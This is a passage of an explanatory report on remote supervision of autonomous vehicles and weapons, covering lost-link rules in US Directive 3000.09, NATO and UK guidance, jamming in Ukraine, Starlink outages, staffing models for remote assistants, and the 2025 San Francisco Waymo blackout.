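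The boundary depends on what counts as a specific target group, which under the 2023 text includes a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. An operator who sends a drone against four tanks seen beside a bridge has selected the targets. If the operator instead sends it to find any tank of that model within 10 km, the drone selects the target and is working as an autonomous weapon.

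### The lost-link rule of 2012

The 2012 directive required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if communications degraded or failed, they would not select and engage any target that an authorised human operator had not previously selected.

Suppose an operator orders a drone to attack a particular lorry and the link then fails. The drone could carry on and hit the lorry. If the lorry had disappeared into a tunnel, the drone could not attack the one behind it instead and would have to circle, return or end its flight.

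The rule stopped a drone that had lost its link from choosing a new target, but not from attacking one already selected when the attack was no longer justified. At 100 km/h, a drone that loses its link 1 km from the lorry arrives 36 seconds later, long enough for a pedestrian to walk 50 metres. If it loses the link 10 km away, it arrives after six minutes, and the operator cannot call off the attack if a bus has parked alongside in the meantime. A remote assistant's advice to a delivery van should expire after a short time for the same reason, but the directive set no expiry time for a selected target.

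### What the 2023 text changed

The sentence about lost communications is missing from the 2023 directive. The table compares it with the other changes that affect links and supervision.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons after link loss | No new targets, if the weapon is on an uncrewed platform | No specific rule |
| When semi-autonomous weapons avoid senior review | If they follow the rule above | If they have no mode intended to work as an autonomous weapon |
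| Supervised weapons that avoid senior review | Local defence of crewed bases and platforms, without selecting people as targets | Also networked defence, and defence of remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, against materiel (equipment) only |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| If the weapon cannot keep to the limits | End the engagement or "seek" operator input | End the engagement or "obtain" operator input |
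| Purpose of testing | To "ensure" that the weapon works as expected | To give "sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Meaning of failure | Includes the effects of jamming and poor communications | The same, but minimising failure does not mean never engaging |
| Specific target group | Not defined | Defined, with classes of target excluded |
| Urgent waiver of senior review | Cannot waive the legal review | Has no such exception, but a separate clause still requires legal review |

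The missing sentence has a limited effect. A weapon that switches to choosing its own targets when the link fails has an autonomous mode, and the 2023 text requires senior review of weapons with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes unless another exemption applies. The 2012 rule also allowed exceptions, because a weapon that broke it could go to the same kind of review.

However, the 2023 test depends on what the designers intended. A semi-autonomous drone with no intended autonomous mode could avoid senior review, yet a software fault could still make it attack the wrong lorry after it loses its link. The general duties to test the weapon and minimise failures still apply, but the 2012 sentence was specific enough for a pass-or-fail check, in which testers could cut the link, present a new target and see whether the weapon attacked it.

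Some of the other changes are stricter. Under the 2012 wording, a weapon that sent a request over a dead link had arguably sought the operator's input. The 2023 wording requires the weapon to obtain that input, so if the link is dead, it has to end the engagement. The limit on area is also useful, because a weapon that has lost contact may still have a long way to fly.

Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the update was "not a major policy change". Paul Scharre, a researcher on military autonomy, told the publication that the old directive required a review but had no procedure for starting one, which the new text added. Both descriptions are fair for the directive as a whole, but neither explains why the department dropped its clearest rule on lost links.

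### Which weapons need a working link

| Weapon | Link needed to engage? | Link needed to stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous, target not yet selected | Yes, if the operator is remote | No, it must not engage without a selection |
| Semi-autonomous, target selected | No, if it can guide itself | Yes, if the operator is to call off the attack |
| Operator-supervised | No | Yes, if the supervisor is remote |
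| Autonomous without supervision | No | It must work within set limits and end an engagement that exceeds them |

If a supervised weapon keeps firing after its link fails, nobody is supervising it. The directive does not expressly require the weapon to stop, but its definitions suggest that it should. The operator must be able to intervene "in the event of a weapon system failure", and the glossary lists jamming and communications degradation among the causes of failure. A weapon that keeps firing when an enemy jams its only link therefore seems to fall outside the definition of a supervised weapon, and would lose its exemption from senior review. To stay within the definition, it would need either a second way for the operator to reach it or an automatic stop. This is an interpretation, and it would be much better for the directive to state the requirement outright.

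Even a perfect link does not guarantee useful supervision. Suppose a defensive system detects ten missiles 10 km away, all approaching at 300 metres a second. They arrive in 33 seconds, so a supervisor who needs five seconds to judge each one can check only six. A two-second round trip on the link still leaves time for six, so the number of missiles limits supervision more than the delay does. This is why the directive exempts supervised defence against sudden or saturation attacks, in which the supervisor can realistically stop the whole system but not approve each shot.

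An unsupervised autonomous weapon depends on limits set in advance. One that flies at 100 km/h for 30 minutes can reach any point within 50 km, an area of about 7,850 square kilometres. If it must stop searching after five minutes, it can cover at most 218 square kilometres, or 1/36 of that area. A time limit can therefore replace some of the protection that a link provides, if the commander knows who and what is likely to be in the smaller area.

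### No requirement for a human in the loop

Both versions of the US directive require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgment before launch, by choosing the weapon, the area and the duration, and then have no contact with the weapon. Neither version contains the phrase "human in the loop", although US policy is often said to require one before a weapon can kill.

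The policy requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three to approve them again before the armed forces field them. Among other things, the officials check that the weapon can stay within limits on time and area and that its design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Horowitz said in 2023 that the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon system.

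The department has said little about how it applies the directive and to which weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell how strict these reviews are, or check whether reviewers ask what each weapon does when its link fails. A congressional watchdog found that the department's AI projects, including weapons, do not always closely follow its own AI guidelines, as Eisner (2026) reports in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. The finding concerns AI guidelines in general, not lost links, but it is a reason not to assume that a finished weapon meets its written requirements.

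### The rewrite ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year. The deadline for the update was 3 September, but no new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is still the latest available. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, observes that this is the first time the directive has had a fixed revision cycle. The 2012 text did, however, require the department to reissue it, cancel it or certify it as current within five years.

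The memorandum says little about links, but two of its provisions could affect them. It requires military AI to be controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". For a drone beyond the horizon, that could mean maintaining a live link, or examining the results after each mission and correcting the software before the next. If an update copied the definition without specifying which meaning applies, it would remain unclear whether a live link is required.

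The memorandum also instructs agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on. Read broadly, this instruction covers a weapon that relies on a commercial satellite network. Such a weapon would then need either a second link or the ability to operate without any link.

Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to the defence secretary a week after the memorandum to object to the speed of the revision. He fears that weaker safeguards and rushed testing could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warns that an adversary could manipulate hastily fielded weapons to cause such incidents, hoping that an ally would then restrict American bases or flights. He says the existing directive ensures that weapons allow for termination. This is broadly right, but for an unsupervised weapon the termination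 may come from its own software rather than a person.

Other critics focus on the definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, wants to update them rather than replace them. CSIS wants a broader definition that treats the software connecting sensors, decisions and weapons as a weapon system in its own right. The rules would then cover more links, such as the one between a distant sensor and the targeting software, where an error or delay can matter as much as one between the operator and the drone.

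Congress has considered going further. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would put the requirement for human judgment into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Weapons would have to:

- allow supervision by human operators;
- include a method of intervention or termination;
- have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control;
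- give controllers adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of target selection data and logic.

These requirements would affect links far more than the 2023 changes did. Monitoring data and manual control both need a link to the weapon, so an autonomous weapon designed to work without one would be hard to justify. But a requirement to allow supervision is weaker than a requirement to maintain it. A weapon whose radio works only near its launch point might comply, unless the law also specified what it must do out of range. The draft would also create a record of failures and near misses, which could show how often lost links cause them.

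The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, includes a section on "operational autonomy requirements" for uncrewed surface vessels. The need for clear rules is growing because the Pentagon wants a new command for drones and other autonomous systems to begin operating by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

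### NATO standards

NATO standardisation agreement (STANAG) 4586 specifies the interfaces that let one country's control station work with another country's uncrewed aircraft. It defines five levels of interoperability, which are in effect levels of control.

| Level | What the station can do | Link to the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receive the aircraft's data through another station | None |
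| 2 | Receive data directly from the aircraft | Downlink |
| 3 | Also control the payload, such as a camera | Both directions |
| 4 | Also control the flight, except launch and recovery | Both directions |
| 5 | Also control launch and recovery | Both directions |

These levels do not measure autonomy. A station with level 5 control might send only waypoints to an aircraft that flies itself, while a station with level 4 control might have a pilot steering by hand. Two stations can hold different levels at the same time. If one controls the flight and another the camera, the person identifying a target may depend on a link that the pilot cannot monitor. The levels also do not determine who has the authority to fire.

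STANAG 4586 mainly standardises the messages, so two systems can both comply with it and still have incompatible radios. STANAG 4660 deals with the C2 link itself.

STANAG 4671 sets airworthiness requirements for fixed-wing uncrewed aircraft with a maximum take-off weight between 150 and 20,000 kg. That range includes the MQ-9 Reaper but not the small drones that dominate the front line in Ukraine. The manufacturer must establish a strategy for handling loss of the C2 link and describe it in the flight manual. The aircraft must automatically try to regain the link, and the crew must get audible and visible alerts when it is completely lost. The manufacturer must also show that delay does not make control unsafe. How much delay is safe depends on the design, as in the civil aviation standard, Volume VI.

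The 2009 edition explicitly excludes deliberate interference with the link and the release of weapons. This is reasonable in a standard about whether an aircraft can fly safely, but it means a certified aircraft could meet every peacetime requirement for loss of link without anyone having tested it against jamming or checked what its weapons do after the link is lost.

NATO's principles for military AI are much more general. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, quotes them as requiring "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. A country could meet these requirements with or without a continuous link.

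### British guidance

The United Kingdom uses stronger language on human control than the United States. In its policy *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, as quoted by The Cove, the UK seeks "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". Joint Service Publication 936, the Ministry of Defence's rules on dependable AI, calls for appropriate human oversight.

In practice the two countries are closer than these phrases suggest. British policy allows human involvement to be either real-time supervision or limits set on the weapon beforehand. Only real-time supervision needs a link, so British policy also has no general rule that a weapon must stop when it loses contact. The policy does make the trade-off clearer, because a commander who cannot supervise a weapon has to rely on the limits, which therefore need to be tighter.

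### Jamming in Ukraine

Jamming means transmitting radio noise that drowns out the signal sent to a receiver. The best evidence of its effect on remotely controlled weapons comes from the war in Ukraine. *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (Watling and Reynolds, 2025) reports that between 60 and 80 per cent of Ukrainian first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets. A pilot flies these small attack drones through a live video link. Jamming is a major cause of the failures, but so are weather, faulty equipment and pilot error. The figure is therefore an upper limit on the share lost to jamming. Drones nevertheless accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment, so armed forces can evidently make great use of an unreliable link when each drone is cheap.

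One response is to let the drone complete the final approach by itself. Bondar (2025), in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, estimates that this autonomous navigation raises the success rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. An attacker would need fewer than two drones per hit on average, instead of five to ten. These are wartime estimates rather than results from controlled trials, and units may use the better drones in easier conditions. Even if the true improvement were half as large, it would be a strong reason to put guidance on board.

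But this is an argument for semi-autonomous weapons, because the operator chooses the target on the screen and the drone follows it after the link fails. The evidence does not show that drones need to choose their own targets. Directive 3000.09 expressly allows this arrangement, in which the operator chooses, and the 2012 rule would have too.

The other response to jamming is to replace the radio with a cable. Russian forces began using drones that unwind a thin optical fibre behind them in 2024, and Ukrainian forces followed. The fibre carries video and commands as light, so radio jamming does not affect them. Twenty kilometres of fibre adds only about 0.1 ms of delay each way. The picture also stays clear near the ground, where a hill or building would block a radio signal.

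The cable can snag or break, its weight reduces the drone's range and payload, and the drone can fly no further than the cable's length. A cable cannot link an operator to an aircraft hundreds of kilometres away. Still, thousands of people have flown drones connected by cable under continuous human control in heavily jammed areas, which disproves the claim that jamming always forces a choice between autonomy and failure.

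The American directive excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand, and gives wire-guided ones as an example. A one-way attack drone that a pilot controls through an optical fibre could therefore fall outside it. If the manufacturer adds software that completes the attack after the fibre breaks, the drone becomes semi-autonomous and the directive applies.

### Dependence on satellites

A satellite link reaches much further than a fibre, but many users can lose it at once. On 24 July 2025 Starlink, the commercial network on which Ukrainian forces rely heavily, failed worldwide for about two and a half hours. Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, said it was down along the entire front. SpaceX, which owns the network, traced the outage to a failure of its internal software, so a loss on this scale can occur without enemy jamming.

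The US Navy had a similar experience in tests when a Starlink outage in August 2025 left about two dozen uncrewed boats drifting off California and halted operations for almost an hour, according to internal documents reported by Reuters. At 30 knots, a boat would have covered about 50 km in that time. Drifting was an acceptable fallback in a test area, but it would have made the boats stationary targets in a battle.

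As with the van's two cellular networks, a backup helps only if the same fault cannot disable both links, so the boats would have needed a second network with a different owner. If the boats were linked by local radio, only one would need the second connection, because it could relay orders to the others. Geostationary satellites could provide that connection, but their delay makes them better suited to sending new orders than to steering by hand.

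More autonomy would have let the boats continue, but it is also risky. In another US Navy test off California in the summer of 2025, one drone boat stalled and a second ran into it. Reuters attributed this and other setbacks to software faults and human error. A boat that cannot reliably avoid a stationary vessel should not continue on its own in busy waters, and it is even less ready to choose targets.

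### More autonomy or narrower use

Supporters of more autonomy argue that an enemy will always try to break the link, and could use a jammer to switch off any weapon that must stop when it loses contact. They say such a rule would leave a ship defenceless during a missile attack, and that a force that accepted it would lose to one that did not. This argument is very strong for missile defence, because few civilian vehicles move like the targets, the area is small, and the ship's crew is usually close enough to stop the gun without a radio.

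Those who want narrower use point out that circumstances change after launch. In its 2021 position on autonomous weapons, the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a ban on those that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. For the rest, it wanted limits on targets, duration, area and scale, as well as effective supervision and the ability to intervene in time. On this view, a commander who cannot maintain supervision over a town should use a different weapon there. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, draws on experience to argue for human judgment, beginning with a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan in 2009.

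People also misidentify targets, even when they can see them directly, as supporters of autonomy can point out. But a person who learns of a mistake can stop, whereas copies of the same software will probably repeat it until someone intervenes, which is impossible if the link is down. The danger is greatest when jamming triggers the switch to autonomy, because the enemy then decides when and where the weapon operates without supervision. An enemy could jam a drone as it passed over a crowded market, which is the sort of manipulation that Gallego fears.

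Both sides can accept a weapon that finishes an attack on a target that a person has recently selected, so they mostly disagree about weapons that select new targets while out of contact. Whether such weapons are acceptable depends on what else is in the area. One that selects and attacks warships far out at sea, within a short time limit, may pose little risk to civilians, but letting it select targets on a road that refugees are using would be indefensible, however bad the jamming.

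The overdue update to Directive 3000.09 could reflect this by restoring the 2012 sentence and giving each selected target an expiry time. The armed forces would lose very little, because drones could still complete their final approach through jamming and supervised weapons could still defend ships and bases. Anyone who wanted a weapon to start choosing its own targets when its link failed would have to say so openly and defend the plan in a senior review.

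## Designing the remote station and staffing it

Even with a good link, someone has to notice a problem, understand it and respond in time. Suppose the example van begins to drift across the centre line at 50 km/h. A person watching several screens might take 4 seconds to look at the right one, 3 seconds to see what is happening and 1 second to press stop. The van would travel 111 metres in those 8 seconds, and a loop delay of 0.2 seconds would add less than 3 metres.

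A remote assistant can also give a wrong answer when the link is working. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, describes the case that raised doubts about whether cars reject bad advice. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The senator's office asks whether an out-of-date picture misled the assistant, but the assistant may equally have misread a current one.

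### What the station should show

The most detailed public proposal for a remote driving workplace is *Psychologisch-technische Anforderungen an einen Teleoperatorarbeitsplatz*, a study by Gary, Maag and colleagues (2025) for BASt, Germany's federal road research institute. They reviewed the research and concluded that it could support only a few minimum requirements, so they based the rest on existing law or on what companies and laboratories already do.

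| Requirement | Main basis |
|---|---|
| Never fewer than 10 video frames a second, and about 24 on average | Experiments, in which driving clearly worsened below 10 |
| Total delay under 300 ms | Experiments, mostly at speeds up to 35 km/h |
| Front view 180° wide and 40° high, plus mirror views | Rules on the driver's view from ordinary vehicles |
| Screens instead of headsets, and a steering wheel and pedals for remote driving | Common practice, and the risk of motion sickness with headsets |
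| Detection of drowsiness and inattention | EU approval rules for new cars |
| 500 lux of light, 1.5 m² of floor space to move in, noise below 70 decibels | German rules for office work |

The station must also show the speed, the speed limit, the current delay, the vehicle's path and whether remote control is active. If a camera or an assistance system fails, a warning must stay on the screen. Staff may rearrange the display but not hide this information. The station must have a physical control that triggers a minimal risk manoeuvre, and someone else in the control centre must also be able to trigger it in case the remote driver is unfit to act.

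The 300 ms limit includes the time the vehicle takes to carry out a command, so it isn't directly comparable to the 200 ms limit in Germany's remote driving ordinance. The Luxembourg research car, at 499 ms, would far exceed the 300 ms limit. Gary and colleagues treat 300 ms as an absolute ceiling and say that city traffic may require a shorter delay. They also apply the limit to remote assistants, although they found no research showing how much delay assistance can tolerate. Waymo's overseas centres, at 250 ms each way, would exceed it too, but the limit has little relevance to a car waiting for advice.

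The requirement for lane-keeping assistance is also questionable. Gary and colleagues acknowledge that it may not help in every situation and could make matters worse when the delay is high. The ordinance requires it only on motorways, which fits the evidence better.

The evidence is thin despite a large literature. Google Scholar searches found about 50 articles a year on remote driving until 2016 and well over 500 in 2022, but few studies establish the point at which driving becomes unsafe, and companies publish little about their stations. The most important requirement may therefore be the final test, in which remote drivers must perform about as well as a driver on board in the conditions where the service will operate.

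Some jobs need more than the minimum. If a car has stood unattended for more than five minutes, something may have moved close to it or underneath it, so Gary and colleagues recommend a view from above and a display of the distance to nearby objects. The van would need both after almost every delivery.

Kalaiyarasan, Simpson and colleagues (2021) describe Project Endeavour's British trials in *Remote operation of Connected and Automated Vehicles*. A safety driver and a test assistant on board continually watched the surroundings and the vehicle's digital displays. British guidance allowed trials with neither on board if a remote operator had the same level of oversight as a safety driver, but the researchers found no clear way for a company to demonstrate this. They considered remote operation most suitable where it brought fewer risks and constraints than having someone on board. Their account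 also suggests a staffing problem, because a company that replaces both people with one remote operator gives that operator two jobs it previously thought needed two people.

### Ranking alerts

Suppose that software monitoring 100 vans raises one false alarm per van every five hours, and the fleet has one real problem an hour. Staff then receive 20 false alarms for every real one, and will probably start to dismiss alarms without checking them properly.

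Fewer false alarms would help most, but the order of the remaining alerts matters too. Dealing with them in order of arrival makes a van on a level crossing wait behind one with a dirty camera. A better order depends on how much harm is possible and how soon. For the van service it might look like this:

| Priority | Example | Response of the station |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | A van on a level crossing or in the way of an ambulance | Sounds a distinctive alarm and opens the video for the first free person |
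| Decide soon | A van blocking a traffic lane | Puts the van at the head of the queue and raises its priority as it waits |
| Wait | A van behind a parked lorry in a quiet street | Adds the van to the queue without a sound |
| Inform | A battery that will need charging in 40 minutes | Shows a note on the fleet map |

Alerts about link quality belong in the same order, since a weak signal matters more for a moving van than for a parked one. The station should also group alerts that share a cause. If 40 vans stop at dark traffic lights, staff need to see a single alert about a power cut affecting 40 vans.

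### A change of console near Nogales

On 25 April 2006 a Predator B, an uncrewed aircraft that US border authorities used for patrols, crashed near Nogales, Arizona. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) accident report, the ground station had two almost identical consoles. The pilot flew the aircraft from one, and the other normally controlled its camera. The lever that controlled the engine's fuel supply on the pilot's console controlled the camera's iris on the other.

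When the pilot's console froze, the pilot transferred control of the aircraft to the camera console. The checklist required matching the levers on the two consoles first, but the pilot was in a hurry and did not. The camera console's lever was in a position that cut off the fuel once control was transferred, and the engine stopped. The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why, and shut down the ground station so that the aircraft would begin its lost-link procedure. That procedure began with a climb, which was impossible without an engine. The aircraft sank below the radio's line of sight and crashed.

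The link had worked, and it had carried a command the pilot did not mean to send. The NTSB blamed the failure to follow the checklist and the absence of an instructor, who should have been in the station. It also criticised the failure to fix repeated console freezes. It later recommended clear warnings of faults such as a stopped engine, presented in order of urgency.

A checklist is weak protection for someone whose console has just frozen. It would be safer for the software to refuse to transfer control until the levers match, or to keep the old settings until the pilot deliberately changes them. A spare console for the van could cause the same kind of accident if its steering wheel was centred while the van was in a bend.

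### Training

The German ordinance requires remote drivers to hold a driving licence and complete special training. Trainees in Las Vegas kept improving for the first 400 to 500 km, which suggests that a short course would not be enough. The Nogales crash suggests that trainees should also practise handling a frozen console, a lost picture and a hurried handover, which ordinary driving gives them little chance to do.

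American companies described their training in letters to Senator Markey in early 2026. Motional's training takes about 60 days and includes practice on a closed course and supervised work. May Mobility starts new staff in simulations, then moves them to private roads and finally to supervised work on public ones. It also turns requests it finds were handled badly into simulations for further practice. Tesla takes staff off active duty for coaching if an audit reveals a gap in their knowledge. These methods are sensible, but none of the three companies mentions in its letter rehearsing for a sudden surge in requests.

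### How many vans one person can supervise

Robotics researchers call the number of machines that one person can handle "fan-out". In a formula that Olsen and Goodrich developed in the early 2000s, it is

F = NT ÷ IT + 1,

where NT is the neglect time, for which a machine can work without attention, and IT is the interaction time, for which it then needs a person. Suppose each van makes one three-minute request every two hours. It works alone for 117 minutes, so

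F = 117 ÷ 3 + 1 = 40,

and 100 vans keep 100 ÷ 40 = 2.5 people busy. If each van makes a request every ten minutes, the neglect time is 7 minutes and fan-out falls to 3.3. The same fleet then needs 30 people.

The formula omits the delays that occur when requests coincide, when people switch between vans and when they fail to notice that a van needs them. Cummings and Mitchell (2008) added these delays to a model of one person supervising several simulated aircraft. The number of aircraft the person was predicted to handle fell by up to 67 per cent, mainly because people did not realise that an aircraft needed attention. Even with highly automated aircraft, it fell by 36 per cent. The same reductions would cut the van's fan-out from 40 to between 13 and 26, although results from simulated aircraft are only a rough guide to vans.

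Coinciding requests alone make 2.5 people too few. If requests arrive at random and vary in length around an average of three minutes, the average wait is

W = P × IT ÷ (c − a),

where c is the number of people on duty, a the average number busy (here 2.5) and P the chance that a van has to wait. P comes from the Erlang C formula, which call centres use to plan their staffing.

| People on duty | Vans that have to wait | Average wait | Vans that wait over a minute |
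|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | 4 min 13 s | 59% |
| 4 | 32% | 38 s | 19% |
| 5 | 13% | 9 s | 6% |
| 6 | 5% | 2 s | 1% |

Five people seems a reasonable choice, although each is busy only half the time. Keeping five seats filled day and night takes 840 hours of work a week. With May Mobility's shifts, which include 6 hours 55 minutes of active work, that requires about 24 full-time employees before allowing for holidays and illness.

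Five people, who together can complete 100 requests an hour, would be overloaded if a power cut made every van ask for help after seven minutes of driving. Within about 15 minutes, more than three-quarters of the fleet would be stopped. The queue would settle at about 83 vans, and each van would then drive for 7 minutes, wait for 50 and receive help for 3.

Calling in 25 more people at a few minutes' notice is unrealistic. Shortening the requests works much better. If a person could confirm in 15 seconds that a junction was clear, the same vans would keep only 3.4 people busy.

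### Watching when nothing happens

People are poor at watching for rare events. Mackworth (1948) had observers watch a pointer that moved round a dial in small steps and report the occasional double step. They missed about 15 per cent of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. Someone watching a van that rarely makes a mistake has a similar task.

Staff who only answer requests, like Waymo's assistants, have more to do than Mackworth's observers, so his results apply to them only partly, but they can still get tired. May Mobility gives its assistants a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, uses 12-hour shifts with a lunch break and other breaks away from the desk. May Mobility's pattern seems safer, particularly at night, but neither company has published error rates by time on shift.

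Gary and colleagues want stations to detect inattention by the standard that Euro NCAP, a car safety testing programme, uses for drivers. Drivers count as inattentive if they look away from the road for at least 3 seconds at a time, or if shorter looks away add up to 10 seconds within half a minute. This standard suits a remote driver with one vehicle. An assistant who turns to a second van's screen would trigger the system while working properly, so Gary and colleagues suggest that the two jobs may need different settings. Such a system also detects only where people look, not whether they have understood what they see.

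### The San Francisco blackout

The blackout of 20 December 2025 tested a real fleet much as the imagined power cut did. Waymo (2026) described it most fully in answers to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point. Waymo says the cars had no notable trouble with dark traffic lights in the first few hours. From about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above normal and a backlog built up. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 pm.

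Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment. The requests had worked in smaller power cuts. During a larger blackout, when the fleet had also grown, the same rule produced far more requests, and a limited number of people had to answer them.

At a hearing in January, Waymo declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). Three weeks later it disclosed 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. More than 96 per cent ended when the car drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, apparently confusing stops with cars. Waymo attributes some of the stops to congestion and other drivers, which is plausible, but its own stationary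 cars caused some of that congestion.

The delays also affected other people. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents with self-driving cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold, including one call that lasted 53 minutes. Most of the incident reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service, because stopping new trips did not move the cars already in the road.

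Those records also suggest that the problems began before 5 pm. At 2.20 pm, firefighters arriving at the substation fire that had caused the blackout found a Waymo car in their way and had to move it. A single car does not disprove Waymo's account of the early hours.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" and did not appear to be a software failure in the cars. Waymo's staffing figures support his view. Even if all of its 70 or so assistants had been free to help San Francisco, 829 cars would have kept them all busy if each car needed 30 seconds of help every six minutes. The 829 cars were not all in the city at once, but the assistants also had other cities to serve.

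The requests also depended on one another, which neither the fan-out formula nor the waiting-time table accounts for. Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology and law, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Helping the second car in a jam achieves nothing until someone has moved the first, so the system has to treat the cars as a group.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer confirmation requests. At a city hearing in March 2026, it described a new triage system and more training for hotline staff, according to SFCTA. Waymo did not say when it would have the capacity to respond faster. Reducing the number of requests is a better remedy than hiring enough staff for the worst day, but marking a blackout does not help with cars that stop because of an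 earthquake or a flood.

San Francisco therefore asked the state to require joint exercises and emergency plans that match the size of each fleet. Waymo told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the new rules to address. The city has the stronger case, because the hotline had failed before. On 8 June 2025, the city's dispatchers made five calls totaling 38 minutes without getting an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor. California's 30-second limit on answering such calls, in force since July 2026, should reduce the time on hold, but it does not shorten the queue of cars waiting for help.

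### What companies disclose

The letters to Senator Markey contain the best public information on who does this work and where.

| Company | Location of remote staff | Numbers or hours disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Coppell (Texas) and Pittsburgh | 12-hour shifts, three or four days in a row |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor | A "relatively small number" of staff, with 80 minutes of breaks per shift |
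| Motional | Las Vegas | None |
| Nuro | United States | None |
| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | About 7.5 hours of active work per shift, for at most five days in a row |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | About 70 assistants on duty for some 3,000 cars |

Waymo's figures give about 43 cars per assistant, so each car can use at most 1.4 minutes of help an hour on average. The ratio on the road is lower, because Waymo counts its whole fleet and some cars are always parked or charging. But the ratio may be much higher for difficult requests, because only a specially trained team in the United States handles collisions and works with the police, and about half of the 70 assistants are in the Philippines.

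None of the seven companies Markey questioned would say how often its vehicles receive remote help. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell whether one assistant for every 43 cars is enough. Waymo argues that the number of requests is a poor measure of its software, because the car resolves most of them before anyone answers. That may be true, but the number still determines how many staff it needs. Regulators should at least see how many requests each company receives in its busiest hour and how long the slowest answers take.

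Senator Markey also objects to Waymo's use of staff abroad, who hold local driving licences instead of American ones. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that he has asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance across the industry. The concern about licences is reasonable, since an assistant may have to know when American law forbids passing a school bus. Testing assistants on the traffic rules where the cars operate would address it more directly than banning foreign centres. Using several distant sites also improves safety, because a blackout in one city cannot close them all.

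### Software that ranks vehicles by need

If staff cannot answer every request at once, software can help them choose which to answer first. *FleetAgent* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI model that describes a vehicle's situation in words and scores its need for help from 0 to 10. The vehicle sends a 40-kilobyte summary of the road, nearby objects and its planned path, rather than video. The description is meant to save staff time when they switch between vehicles.

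The researchers tested FleetAgent on 1,982 recorded driving situations, some of which they had deliberately given a bad plan. They counted a score as a failure if it was below the human-checked score or more than two points above it. FleetAgent failed in 12 per cent of cases and the general-purpose models in 14 to 16 per cent, though chance could explain the gap between FleetAgent and the best of those models. FleetAgent also took 4.4 seconds to respond, in which time the van would travel 61 metres at top speed. That is fast enough to sort a queue of stationary vans but too slow to prevent a collision.

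A more basic weakness is that FleetAgent relies on what the vehicle has detected. If the van's software misses a cyclist, the summary omits the cyclist, and the score will probably be low when help is most needed. The scale also suits the blackout badly, because it gives 10 to an immediate danger and 5 to a manoeuvre that is safe but inefficient. A car waiting in front of an ambulance might therefore score only 5.

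Fixed rules could correct part of this by moving a vehicle up the queue, whatever its score, if it is near a fire, on a level crossing or in a bus lane. Peng and colleagues have not yet tested the system with remote staff. A useful trial would give staff a simulated blackout, with and without the ranking, and measure how long the most urgent vehicle waits.

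## Securing, testing and proving the link

A remote station that can command every van in a fleet is an attractive target because someone who takes it over could stop or misdirect a hundred vans at once, rather than endangering one street by breaking into a single van. A company therefore has to show that its link can resist attack as well as ordinary failure, and support its claims with tests on the real route.

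### What needs protecting

The example van must accept commands only from authorized people. It must also detect commands that someone has altered in transit or recorded and resent. Outsiders should not be able to watch the video.

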